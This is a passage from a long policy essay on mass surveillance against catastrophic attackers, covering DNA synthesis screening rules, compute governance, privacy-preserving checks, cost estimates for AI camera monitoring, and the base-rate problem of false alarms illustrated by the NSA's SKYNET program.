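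Ćirković would rather intervene earlier, by mapping which technologies lead to which others, like the "tech trees" in strategy games. Researchers could then foresee a black-ball technology and avoid developing it. Ćirković admits that a comprehensive map is a long way off. A good map would also help attackers, and it would prevent nothing unless every country agreed to stay out of the research areas it marked as dangerous.

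### Which objections would settle the matter

A cheap defence that was already in place would make universal surveillance unnecessary for the weapon it stopped, but not for other weapons. Successful mapping would also make it unnecessary for a weapon if it kept that weapon from being invented. A small number of would-be attackers would make surveillance unnecessary only if the weapon stayed so difficult that hardly any of them could use it. Otherwise, having fewer of them would only delay the first attack.

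The record of governments makes surveillance less attractive. If Tabarrok is right about how dangerous governments are, that record would be a reason to refuse the system even if there were no other protection against attacks. But it cannot make surveillance unnecessary, because someone could still attack however badly states behave.

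## The case for narrower or privacy-preserving monitoring

Someone who fears both lone attackers and governments may conclude that states should monitor some things, but not everyone's whole life. One way to do this is chokepoint monitoring, in which the state watches only the scarce materials, services or equipment that an attack needs. The other is privacy-preserving monitoring, in which software may search a great deal of data but officials see only the few results that matter.

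Bostrom also recommends some targeted measures. For biology, he suggests background checks and monitoring of staff in some laboratories, licences for amateur biohackers, and restricted access to some advanced instruments. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA for everyone, so nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. He thinks such measures would give partial protection against a limited set of black balls.

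### How DNA synthesis screening works

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. Somebody who wanted a dangerous virus could try to use the same service instead of stealing a sample from a laboratory. In 2006 a customer bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not adequately vetted the purchase. That year, a US advisory board recommended that the government focus on the point at which a digital sequence becomes physical DNA (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*).

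Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene. Software compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks that the institution exists, that the customer works there, and that the delivery address makes sense. If the sequence matches nothing in the database and the customer is genuine, the supplier makes the DNA.

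A match goes to an expert, who works out what the sequence does and whether it fits the customer's research. Many matches are innocent, because vaccine developers need genes from dangerous viruses, and harmless organisms share some genes with harmful ones. The expert may ask the customer to explain the order, or call the institution's biosafety officer. The supplier then ships the DNA, refuses the order or reports it to the authorities.

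Screening DNA orders is far less intrusive than a freedom tag, because it affects only people who order DNA, and the supplier learns little about them beyond what they ordered and where they work. It also gives the experts a better starting point. Someone who orders part of a dangerous virus is still very unlikely to be an attacker, but is much more likely to be one than a person chosen at random.

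### The rules in late 2026

The United States has the strongest rules of the three main Western jurisdictions, but they are not yet fully in force. The government published voluntary guidance in 2010 and made screening a condition of federal research funding in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days. The White House issued it on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security.)

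Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. These suppliers must submit every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, to a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The first stage of the 2024 rules set the threshold at 200, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Suppliers must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the main change as a move from suppliers vouching for themselves to official verification. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

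The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Bostrom would keep them out of most laboratories. The US government allows them, but new ones must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use.

The main gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. By one estimate, 25 per cent of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports several other concerns from biosecurity experts:

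- Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but finds some of its key wording vague. He hopes it will push suppliers to screen all their customers, which would make it harder for a skilled person working alone to get DNA for an attack.
- Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy applies only to new synthesisers. It encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones but does not make them do so. Researchers can also modify DNA in ways that do not require synthesising it from scratch.
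- Drew Endy of Stanford warns that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money to do it.

The policy will take full effect in October 2027, and a later president could change it. Congress could close the funding gap by passing a law that covers every supplier. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced such a bill in January 2026, and Cotton's office lists the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies among the bill's supporters. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have signed an open letter for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Suppliers that screen have a commercial reason to want a law, because competitors can currently save money by not screening.

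Britain relies on voluntary guidance, the government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, published in October 2024. Ministers were considering a screening law in August 2026, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

The EU would go further than either country. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025, partly because national screening rules differ or do not exist. Most of the act concerns the competitiveness of European biotechnology (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), but it would also make screening compulsory for every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU. Fines could reach 5 per cent of a company's annual global revenue. Health ministers first debated it on 16 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European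 biotech directive*, and Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares this approach with voluntary guidance and with conditions on EU research funding. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent studies for the UK and the EU found that inaction could cost much more than screening. That result depends on how likely an attack is, which is unknown.

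### How much screening catches

Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide have a screening process that outsiders can identify. The share of orders screened is higher than this suggests, because the largest suppliers usually screen and some others may screen without saying so. For example, BGI, a large Chinese supplier, says it follows the standards of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, even though China has no national screening rules.

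American law could have a wide reach because US customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. Any foreign company that wanted to sell to them would have to screen. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. The November policy will probably do less, since it covers only buyers with federal funding.

A supplier's screening process may not work. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered material that suppliers should have questioned. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped it, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the consortium. This result is the best argument for having NIST test screeners instead of trusting suppliers' own descriptions. Screening also has to keep up with AI tools that can design sequences unlike any known hazard. Major suppliers have updated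 their software in response, but its performance still varies.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, about 72 per cent of all suppliers (0.8 × 0.9) would catch a dangerous order, and an attacker who chose a supplier at random would have a 28 per cent chance of finding one that would not. Attackers would choose a lax supplier if they could identify one, so another goal is to prevent them from learning which suppliers are lax.

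Zakaria and colleagues treat screening as one of several layers of protection, with other layers to catch the attackers it misses. If it were the only protection against a pathogen that could kill billions, a 28 per cent failure rate would be far too high. If three independent layers each missed 28 per cent of attackers, about 2 per cent would get past all of them (0.28 × 0.28 × 0.28). But real layers are not fully independent. A trusted scientist at a respected institution might pass every check for the same reason.

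### Computing clusters and chemicals

Some researchers want to monitor large AI computing clusters in a similar way, because a very capable AI model could help people make weapons or could itself be dangerous. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power is unusually easy to govern. Large clusters are hard to hide, officials can count chips and deny them to particular users, and very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Governments could therefore track chip sales, ask cloud companies to identify their largest customers, and require developers to report big training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in 2025.

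Hardware is more of a chokepoint for training a model than for using it, because once a developer has released a model for download, anyone can run copies on far less hardware than training required. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold on training operations gradually misses more of the models it was meant to catch.

Controls on chemicals are older. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, must declare their work with listed chemicals and admit international inspectors. The EU restricts public sales of certain ingredients for explosives and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. Many of these chemicals have ordinary uses, so officials must consider the quantity and the buyer as well as the substance. The EESC (2026), an EU advisory body, recommends treating risky biotechnology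 products much like the ingredients of illegal drugs, by licensing the people who receive them.

### Searching without looking

All these controls depend on a chokepoint. If a weapon can be made from common materials alone, the state has to look for suspicious behaviour among everyone, and the remaining way to protect privacy is to limit what anyone learns from the search.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, used bomb-sniffing dogs to explain privacy-preserving monitoring in a 2018 talk, *The Future of Surveillance*. A guard who opens a bag sees everything in it, but if a dog sniffs the bag instead, the guard learns only whether it might contain explosives. Garfinkel argued that AI could search messages or video in the same way, so that no human would see the data unless the software found something.

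Cryptography can go further by hiding the data even from the organisation that does the checking. Suppose a DNA company wants to check an order against a secret list of hazards. The company does not want to reveal its customer's design, and the list's keeper does not want to publish a catalogue of dangerous sequences. A toy version of the check works as follows, if all the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23:

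1. Both sides use the same public rule to turn sequences into code numbers. The two hazards on the list have the codes 3 and 8. The company's order also has the code 3.
2. The keeper picks a secret number, 4, and raises each hazard's code to that power. This gives 12 and 2, and the keeper sends these scrambled codes to the company.
3. The company picks its own random number, 5. It raises its order's code to the fifth power, gets 13, and sends this to the keeper.
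4. The keeper raises 13 to the fourth power and returns the result, 18.
5. The company raises 18 to the ninth power, which in this arithmetic cancels the fifth power from step 3. The result is 12, which is on the scrambled list, so the order matches a hazard.

An order with the code 6 would have produced 8, which is not on the scrambled list. The keeper sees only the number 13, which could have come from any order, because the company picks a new random number each time. The company learns that its order matches but cannot unscramble the rest of the list. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secrets by trial and error, so real systems use much larger ones. SecureDNA, a screening service based in Switzerland, uses a more elaborate method that splits the secret key among several servers.

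This method suits DNA because the software can look for particular sequences. It is much harder to apply to a freedom tag, which has to recognise an activity that may never have happened before. Cryptographers can run an AI classifier on encrypted data, but this takes far more computing power than running it on unencrypted data. If the classifier flags someone, a person still has to look at the video, so every innocent person flagged loses some privacy.

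Andrew Trask and colleagues, including Garfinkel, give a general account of such systems in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). Bostrom uses the term "structured transparency" for safeguards on a surveillance state, but they apply it to any flow of information. The aim is to let people use information for an agreed purpose and for nothing else. They divide the problem into five parts, which the DNA example can illustrate:

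- Input privacy: the keeper of the list cannot read the order.
- Output privacy: nobody can work back from the result to information that should stay hidden.
- Input verification: the sequence that the company checks is the one it will really make.
- Output verification: the company can confirm that the keeper ran the agreed check.
- Flow governance: no one can change these rules without the approval of the people who are supposed to control them.

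The toy check provides the first of these and some of the second. A dishonest company could still submit one sequence and make another, and a dishonest keeper could use the wrong list.

### Could surveillance increase liberty?

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) proposes an ambitious goal called "provably beneficial surveillance". The system would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing people at least as much liberty as they have today, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to develop most technologies. Nielsen uses "provably" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and strong practical safeguards elsewhere. Nobody could prove the whole system safe, because mathematics cannot prove how people and institutions will behave.

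Nielsen is encouraged by how little anyone has tried, but does not offer a design. Most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight, seldom divide the work among organisations with different motives, and often face no competition. Nielsen also notes that Apple knows far more about its customers than the Stasi knew about most citizens, yet seems to do them little harm.

The comparison with Apple is not very reassuring. As Nielsen acknowledges, Apple does not have power of life and death over its customers. Customers can also switch companies more easily than citizens can switch states. Nielsen also thinks surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing, so competition may be hard to arrange.

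### Who controls the system

A secret list protects people only if the people who compile it can be trusted. In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to compare photos that users uploaded to its cloud service with a secret list of known images of child abuse. Apple would have learned about matching photos only after an account had about 30 of them. Security researchers objected that, even if the cryptography worked, the same software could search for anything on the list. A government could demand the addition of other images, such as political ones, and users would have no way of knowing. Apple said it would refuse such demands, but it abandoned the plan in December 2022.

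The science-fiction writer David Brin would rely on openness instead. Brin expects cameras to become so small and cheap that laws against surveillance will mainly hide it from the public. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), Brin argues that citizens should be able to watch officials as closely as officials watch them. People could then catch anyone who abused the system, and use that power to defend some privacy in their most intimate moments. Under this approach, the freedom officers in Bostrom's Panopticon would wear tags too, and the public could see the recordings.

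The security expert Bruce Schneier replied in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008) that equal access to information does not give people equal power. A police officer who sees someone's identity card can search for that person in police databases and perhaps make an arrest, but seeing the officer's card gives the citizen no comparable power. Brin rejected the criticism and regards knowledge as the best means of reducing such inequalities. That seems right only where courts and newspapers can act on a recording of misconduct. Brin's remedy is also hard to combine with a list of dangerous sequences, because publishing the list would help attackers. The public would have to rely on auditors allowed to see it.

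Even if software is proven to reveal only matches, a government could replace it. Dividing the keys among institutions in several countries would make a secret change harder, but a government could still pass a new law or leave the arrangement. The potential damage depends on what the system collects. A government that took over a DNA screening service could learn what biologists were ordering and block their work, while one that replaced the software on everyone's freedom tags would have a camera and a microphone on every citizen.

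## What continuous AI monitoring would cost, and how many people it would still need

In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated that having AI watch every security camera in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year, which a large country could afford. The estimate is in *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now*, an essay about a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War.

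The sum depends on the price of a token, the unit in which AI companies measure and bill the data that their models process. In text, a token is about four characters. Models also turn images, video and sound into tokens, as Google's *Understand and count tokens* explains. Patel assumes 100 million cameras, one frame from each camera every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame, and a price of $0.10 per million tokens:

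- A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so each camera supplies 3.15 million frames.
- At 1,000 tokens per frame, that makes 3.15 billion tokens.
- At $0.10 per million tokens, one camera costs about $315 a year.
- For 100 million cameras, the total is $31.5 billion.

This pays only for the analysis. Somebody would still have to collect the footage, much of which belongs to households and businesses.

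If each wearer of a freedom tag had one camera, the same rate would cost $315 per person per year, more than twice the $140 Bostrom considers affordable. A brief action could also be missed in the ten seconds between frames. At one frame a second, the cost would be about $3,150.

### Pictures and sound at current prices

Compared with Google's current models, Patel assumes too many tokens and too low a price per token. According to Google's *Media resolution*, the Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models use 70 tokens per video frame by default, which the company considers enough to recognise most actions. They use 280 for reading dense text or seeing small details. Google Cloud charges $0.25 per million video tokens for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model, and $0.30 for the newer 3.5 Flash-Lite. One camera running all year would then cost:

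| Assumptions | One frame every ten seconds | One frame a second |
|---|---|---|
| Patel: 1,000 tokens per frame, $0.10 per million | $315 | $3,154 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 70 tokens per frame | $55 | $552 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 70 tokens per frame | $66 | $662 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 280 tokens per frame | $265 | $2,649 |

Bostrom's system would sometimes need the most detailed setting, because a 70-token frame might show that somebody is typing but not what they are typing. The software could reserve that setting for when the wearer faces a screen. The tag also has several cameras, and sending four views to the model would quadruple the cost.

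Sound takes 25 tokens a second, so a year of continuous listening with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs about $237, more than analysing a frame every ten seconds. Skipping silence would reduce this. If the model also wrote a 50-token description of the wearer's activity every minute, that would add $66 a year. Frames, sound and descriptions together would cost about $370 a year at the slow frame rate and $960 at the fast one.

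These figures assume that the model analyses each moment almost in isolation. To connect today's purchase with last month's reading, it needs a record of the wearer's past. Rereading a 5,000-token record every minute would add $788 a year at full price, or about $120, including storage, if Google's discount for already stored text always applied.

The price also depends on how the system runs the model. Google halves the price for work that can wait, but Bostrom wants analysis in real time. Google also sells a model for live conversation at $0.002 a minute for video and $0.005 a minute for audio, or nearly $3,700 a year to run both continuously. Monitoring needs quick answers but rarely a conversation, so a state would have little reason to pay this for everyone.

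The model can also choose which parts of a recording to look at, which cuts the number of tokens by up to 88 per cent, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens*. On a test with hour-long videos, Gemini 3.7 Flash answered about 90 per cent of questions correctly at a cost of close to $0.10 each. At that price, asking one question about every hour of a person's year would cost about $876. However, a monitoring system would also need a way to choose its questions, which the test supplies.

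The cheapest design would put a small classifier on the tag and send only unusual footage to a larger model. If the classifier sent 5 per cent of the footage, the $960 cost of analysis would fall to about $48. But the larger model could not catch anything the classifier missed, because it would never receive that footage.

### Upload, storage, batteries and hardware

The system also has to transmit and store the data. If a compressed frame takes 50 kilobytes and sound takes 2 kilobytes a second, each wearer uploads about 1,640 gigabytes a year at one frame a second. At an assumed 10 cents per gigabyte, that costs $164 a year. Sending one frame every ten seconds reduces the data to 221 gigabytes and the cost to $22.

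The average price does not show how much crowds would strain mobile networks. At the faster rate, a stadium of 60,000 people would upload about 25 gigabits per second, and operators build mobile networks mainly for downloading. Tags could store footage and send it later, but that would be too late to stop a quick attack.

Storage is cheap if the state deletes recordings quickly. Thirty days of footage at the faster rate takes up about 135 gigabytes per person. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing that much costs $32 a year, while storing a full year of footage would cost nearly $400 a year. The written descriptions take up only about 105 megabytes per person per year, so a state could delete the video and keep a minute-by-minute account of everyone's life indefinitely.

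Battery life is a harder constraint. A tag that used 1.5 watts to film and transmit would need 36 watt-hours a day. A typical phone battery holds about 15, so it would power the tag for roughly ten hours, and a full day would require a battery more than twice that size, worn around the neck. The tag could charge at home while indoor cameras took over. Electricity would cost about $2 a year, and a $150 tag that lasted three years would add $50 a year.

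| Yearly cost per wearer | One frame every ten seconds | One frame a second |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of pictures | $66 | $662 |
| Analysis of sound | $237 | $237 |
| Written descriptions | $66 | $66 |
| Upload | $22 | $164 |
| Storage for 30 days | $4 | $32 |
| Tag and electricity | $52 | $52 |
| Total | $447 | $1,213 |

The total leaves out indoor cameras, repairs, staff and any record of the wearer's past. For 8.2 billion people, the slower system would cost about $3.7 trillion a year and the faster one $9.9 trillion, compared with $1.15 trillion at Bostrom's price. A rich country could pay the faster system's $1,213 per person if its government feared an attack enough, but that is more than the average annual income in some of the poorest countries.

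### How quickly the price could fall

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If AI analysis gets cheaper at that rate and other costs stay the same, the slower system, which takes a picture every ten seconds, would cost between $115 and $152 per person after one year. Bostrom's $140 is therefore a realistic price for that system. The faster system would still cost between $345 and $441, including about $250 for things other than AI.

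The decline could be slower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes a factor of about 1.3 a year to hardware and 3.2 to better algorithms, but the factor for algorithms could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.8. At 1.5, the cost of analysis would only halve each year, and the slower system would take about three years to fall below $140. These estimates come from tests of text, so the cost of analysing video might fall at a different rate.

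Google's prices show why a government's bill might not fall even if the cost of a fixed level of ability does. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite costs $0.075 per million video tokens, a quarter of the price of 3.5 Flash-Lite. But the 2.0 models use more tokens per frame (258), so analysing one frame a second for a year costs about $610 with the old model and $662 with the new one. A buyer who always chose the latest cheap model would get better analysis for slightly more money. To save money, the state would have to decide that an older model's ability was good enough to catch attackers. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

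### How many reviewers?

If the software raised one alert per person per year and a reviewer spent five minutes on each, checking the alerts for 8.2 billion people would take 41 billion minutes, or 683 million hours, a year. A full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year, so the system would need about 380,000 reviewers. Roughly 78,000 of them would be working at any moment, with more needed at busy times. At $20,000 per reviewer per year, they would cost less than a dollar a year per person monitored.

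If the software raises one alert per person per day, the system needs about 140 million reviewers, or one for every 59 people. The Stasi had the same ratio in 1989, counting both employees and informants. The reviewers' wages would be nearly $340 per citizen, more than twice Bostrom's budget for the whole system. AI therefore removes the labour limit only if alerts are rare, which depends on the software's error rates.

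The staffing total must also include the police who follow up alerts. If 1 per cent of alerts led to a two-hour visit by two officers, one alert per person per year would require about 180,000 full-time officers, and one alert per person per day would require about 66 million. Better software could reduce the number of visits, but officers would still have to carry out any physical searches.

Stronger models could take over much of the desk work. Five minutes of a reviewer's time costs about 93 cents at the wage assumed above, while a question about an hour of video costs about 10 cents. If a second model closed 99 per cent of the daily alerts, 1.4 million reviewers could handle the rest, and the model would cost about $37 per citizen per year. It could also question the wearer, since current models can hold a spoken conversation. But it could dismiss a real attacker because an innocent explanation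 convinced it, just as one might convince a person. Two models that learned from similar data may also make the same mistakes, so a second opinion from software is worth less than one would conclude from these figures alone.

Keeping a person in charge of the final decision does not guarantee careful review. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems that governments from the United States to China use for surveillance, policing or military purposes. It found that staff often failed to follow the rules for human oversight, which made the oversight meaningless. A reviewer who sees a hundred false alarms in a shift has a strong incentive to approve the software's advice without looking closely. OpenAI screens chats for threats of violence and still has people review what its software flags.

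People would still be needed even if software reviewed every alert. Courts would have to hear appeals, auditors check the system, and technicians repair it. If one tag in a thousand broke or ran out of power each day, the system would lose track of 8.2 million people daily. Most would have an innocent explanation, but someone would have to find those who did not answer a call.

### What is already running

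The AI towers on the US–Mexico border are among the clearest examples of software that monitors continuously and alerts people only when it detects something. *The global net* (Anna, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation of them. US Customs and Border Protection has at least 350 towers, and more than a million people live within their view, mostly in Mexico. Radar detects movement, a camera zooms in, and software distinguishes people from animals and vehicles before alerting an agent. The towers can capture a detailed image from up to two miles away and follow someone from one tower's range into the next.

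The government plans to spend $1 billion on 1,500 new towers, or about $670,000 each. The agency says existing towers have helped agents catch significantly more people and discouraged others from crossing, but this is its own assessment of a programme it wants to expand. The towers also have a much easier task than Bostrom's freedom tags. Anyone on an empty stretch of desert is already suspicious, whereas a tag would have to find a suspicious action among billions of normal ones.

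Elsewhere in the United States, police use networks of roadside cameras, such as Flock Safety's, to read licence plates. The software can search for a particular car across many places without anyone watching the footage, though police have misused such networks. In London, police used live facial recognition at a Premier League match in October 2026 and planned to introduce it on Oxford Street by December. Police in India used facial recognition to find and arrest people on their way to protests. All of these systems mainly look for a person or vehicle already on a list, so they show that AI can locate known suspects cheaply, but not that it can discover unknown ones.

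China has the most cameras. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026), it has more than 600 million, increasingly with AI and facial recognition. Using a video model to examine a frame from every camera every ten seconds would cost about $40 billion a year, at $66 per camera. Hong Kong plans to expand its network to 60,000 cameras within two years, and its police will receive live feeds from some shopping centres around the clock.

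Besides cameras, the Chinese system includes the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) reviews reports on the platform, which links identity cards to people's physical features and searches for behaviour that the authorities associate with instability. It comes closer to searching for unknown suspects than a face-matching camera does. But officials have sometimes acted on uncertain predictions, and the fact that they intervened against someone the software flagged does not prove that the person was dangerous.

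People have also begun to use language models in this work. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that it traced to China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights protests on social media. In their sales material, the users claimed that the tool sent its findings to Chinese authorities. This is good evidence that someone was using a language model to help build such a tool, but much weaker evidence that police relied on it or that it worked.

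Intelligence agencies reveal even less. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) concludes that they probably use AI to map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. The campaign group had to infer much of this from leaks, procurement notices and public statements. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6 said their agencies used AI for tasks including summarising material and finding key information in large amounts of data, but they gave no error rates or number of plots found.

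When Edward Snowden leaked its documents, the US National Security Agency was collecting more data than it could analyse. James Ball, a journalist who worked on the *Guardian*'s reporting of the leak, argues in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that AI has removed this obstacle, so pervasive surveillance now depends only on policy and budgets. His argument is convincing for his main example, a government that wants to identify protesters and follow their organisers, because protesters usually announce what they are doing. It is less convincing for a lone attacker, who may leave no sign for the software to recognise.

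## False alarms and missed attackers when the target is one in a million

If one person in a million is an attacker, there are 8,200 attackers among the world's 8.2 billion people. Suppose software screens everybody once, flags 99 per cent of the attackers, and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. These would be excellent error rates for such a difficult task, but the software would still flag about 8.2 million innocent people along with 8,118 attackers.

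### Why almost every alarm is false

Precision, the share of flagged people who are attackers, follows from Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The part before the division sign is the share of the population that the software flags correctly, which is 0.99 × 0.000001, or 0.00000099. The part after it is the total share that the software flags, rightly or wrongly, about 0.001. Dividing the two gives 0.00099, so roughly one flagged person in a thousand is an attacker.

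The rule is easier to follow with odds. Before screening, the odds that a given person is an attacker are 1 to a million. A flag multiplies those odds by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate (0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990), raising them to about 1 to 1,010. A flag is strong evidence, but it would have to be about a thousand times stronger to make guilt as likely as innocence. If the world had only eight attackers, about one flag in a million would be correct.

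Bostrom expects a frightened public to accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. To reach that ratio while catching 99 per cent of attackers, the software could flag no more than 811,800 innocent people. This is a false positive rate of about one in ten thousand, a tenth of the rate in the example.

Whether a thousand false alarms per attacker is too many depends on what officers do to the people flagged. If each attacker would kill a million people, and a follow-up always prevented the attack, each follow-up would save about 990 lives on average. That easily justifies a phone call to each person flagged, but the same calculation would also justify imprisoning them, which is a reason not to rely on it alone.

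*Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* discusses this problem for forensic evidence. A threshold chosen only to maximise utility depends on what share of the suspects are guilty. The legal scholar E. K. Cheng argues that courts must also keep the chance of a false conviction low. According to a maxim attributed to the jurist William Blackstone, it is better to let ten guilty people go free than to convict one innocent person. This is close to the reverse of Bostrom's ratio, but the maxim concerns ordinary criminals, who could not each destroy a city.

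### The attackers who get through

In the example, the software flags 99 per cent of the attackers and misses 82. If each of those 82 destroyed a city and killed a million people, 82 million people would die. If the weapon were a pathogen, missing even one attacker would be too many. To have a 90 per cent chance of missing nobody, the software would need a sensitivity of about 99.9987 per cent, and the police would also have to stop everyone it flagged.

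A simple model shows how steeply false alarms can rise as operators lower the threshold for suspicion. Suppose the software gives each person a suspicion score, and the scores of attackers and innocent people form two bell curves of the same width. If the centres of the curves are 5.4 standard deviations apart, one possible threshold reproduces the error rates in the example. Moving the threshold gives the other rows:

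| False positive rate | Innocent people flagged | Attackers missed | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 million | 8 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 8.2 million | 82 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 820,000 | 370 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.0001% | 8,200 | 2,080 | 1 in 2.3 |

With this software, the state would have to miss about 370 attackers to reach Bostrom's hundred-to-one ratio. If it wanted nearly half of all flags to be right, it would miss a quarter of the attackers. Better software would move the curves further apart and improve every row, but the operators would still have to choose a threshold.

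A government setting the threshold has to weigh the harm from missed attacks, which favours a lower threshold, against the harm to innocent people who are flagged, which favours a higher one. For a pathogen that could kill billions, it would probably choose the threshold in the first row or an even lower one. The police would then have at least 82 million people to investigate, and could easily dismiss a real attacker among them.

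### Looking for terrorists in data

The US National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, found in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) that data mining had helped companies detect consumer fraud, but that it was less helpful against terrorism because so little is known about which patterns indicate that someone is planning an attack. The report also found no scientific consensus that behavioural surveillance, which is closer to what a freedom tag would do, was ready for operational use in counterterrorism.

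The National Research Council committee, which included a former US defence secretary, called the automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal", in a passage quoted by Blown to Bits (2008), a blog about digital technology. The council still wanted governments to give high priority to detecting attacks in advance.

AI has weakened part of this conclusion. The data-mining programs of 2008 mostly had to learn from past cases, and there were few. A current language model contains a great deal of information about chemistry, biology and human behaviour, and can recognise that a series of purchases could be used to make a weapon even if nobody has made that weapon before.

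The shortage of cases still makes it hard to know how well such a model works. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the software misses fewer than 1 per cent of attackers, testers would have to try it on about 300 real attackers, and it would have to catch them all. (If it missed exactly 1 per cent, the chance of catching 299 in a row would be 0.99^299, or just under 5 per cent.) Testers could hire people to act as attackers, but they would have to assume that real attackers behave the same way. False alarms are much easier to measure, because innocent people are plentiful.

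The US National Security Agency (NSA) ran into this shortage when it tried to find al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. The NSA's leaked *SKYNET* slides describe software that searched the records of about 55 million mobile phones for people whose travel and phone use resembled those of couriers. The agency had seven known courier phones to test it on. It hid each in turn, trained the software on the others, and checked whether the software could find the hidden one.

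The first method compared every phone with the average of the known couriers' phones. With its threshold set to find half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of other phones. A random forest, a more advanced method, reduced this to 0.18 per cent. Training it on additional phones, taken from intelligence reports that mentioned couriers, reduced the rate to 0.008 per cent, which is 1/2,500 of the first method's rate.

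Even so, among 55 million phones, a rate of 0.18 per cent would mean about 99,000 false alarms, and 0.008 per cent would mean 4,400. Both figures assume that the software misses half of the couriers. The lower rate is slightly below the one in ten thousand that Bostrom's ratio requires, but at that rate the software in the global example would miss 4,100 attackers and flag 656,000 innocent people, or 160 for every attacker it caught.

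Some evidence suggests that the software had found a real pattern. Of the 100 phones it ranked highest, six were already NSA targets, 46 times the number expected by chance. The slides do not show how many of the other 94 belonged to unknown couriers. The software also apparently flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, according to Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016). Zaidan often travelled to conflict areas to report, so his movements resembled a courier's.

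Seven phones are far too few to measure sensitivity, since each one changes the result by 14 percentage points. An expert quoted in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* thought the random forest was a good method but the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative.

### Why faces are easier than intentions

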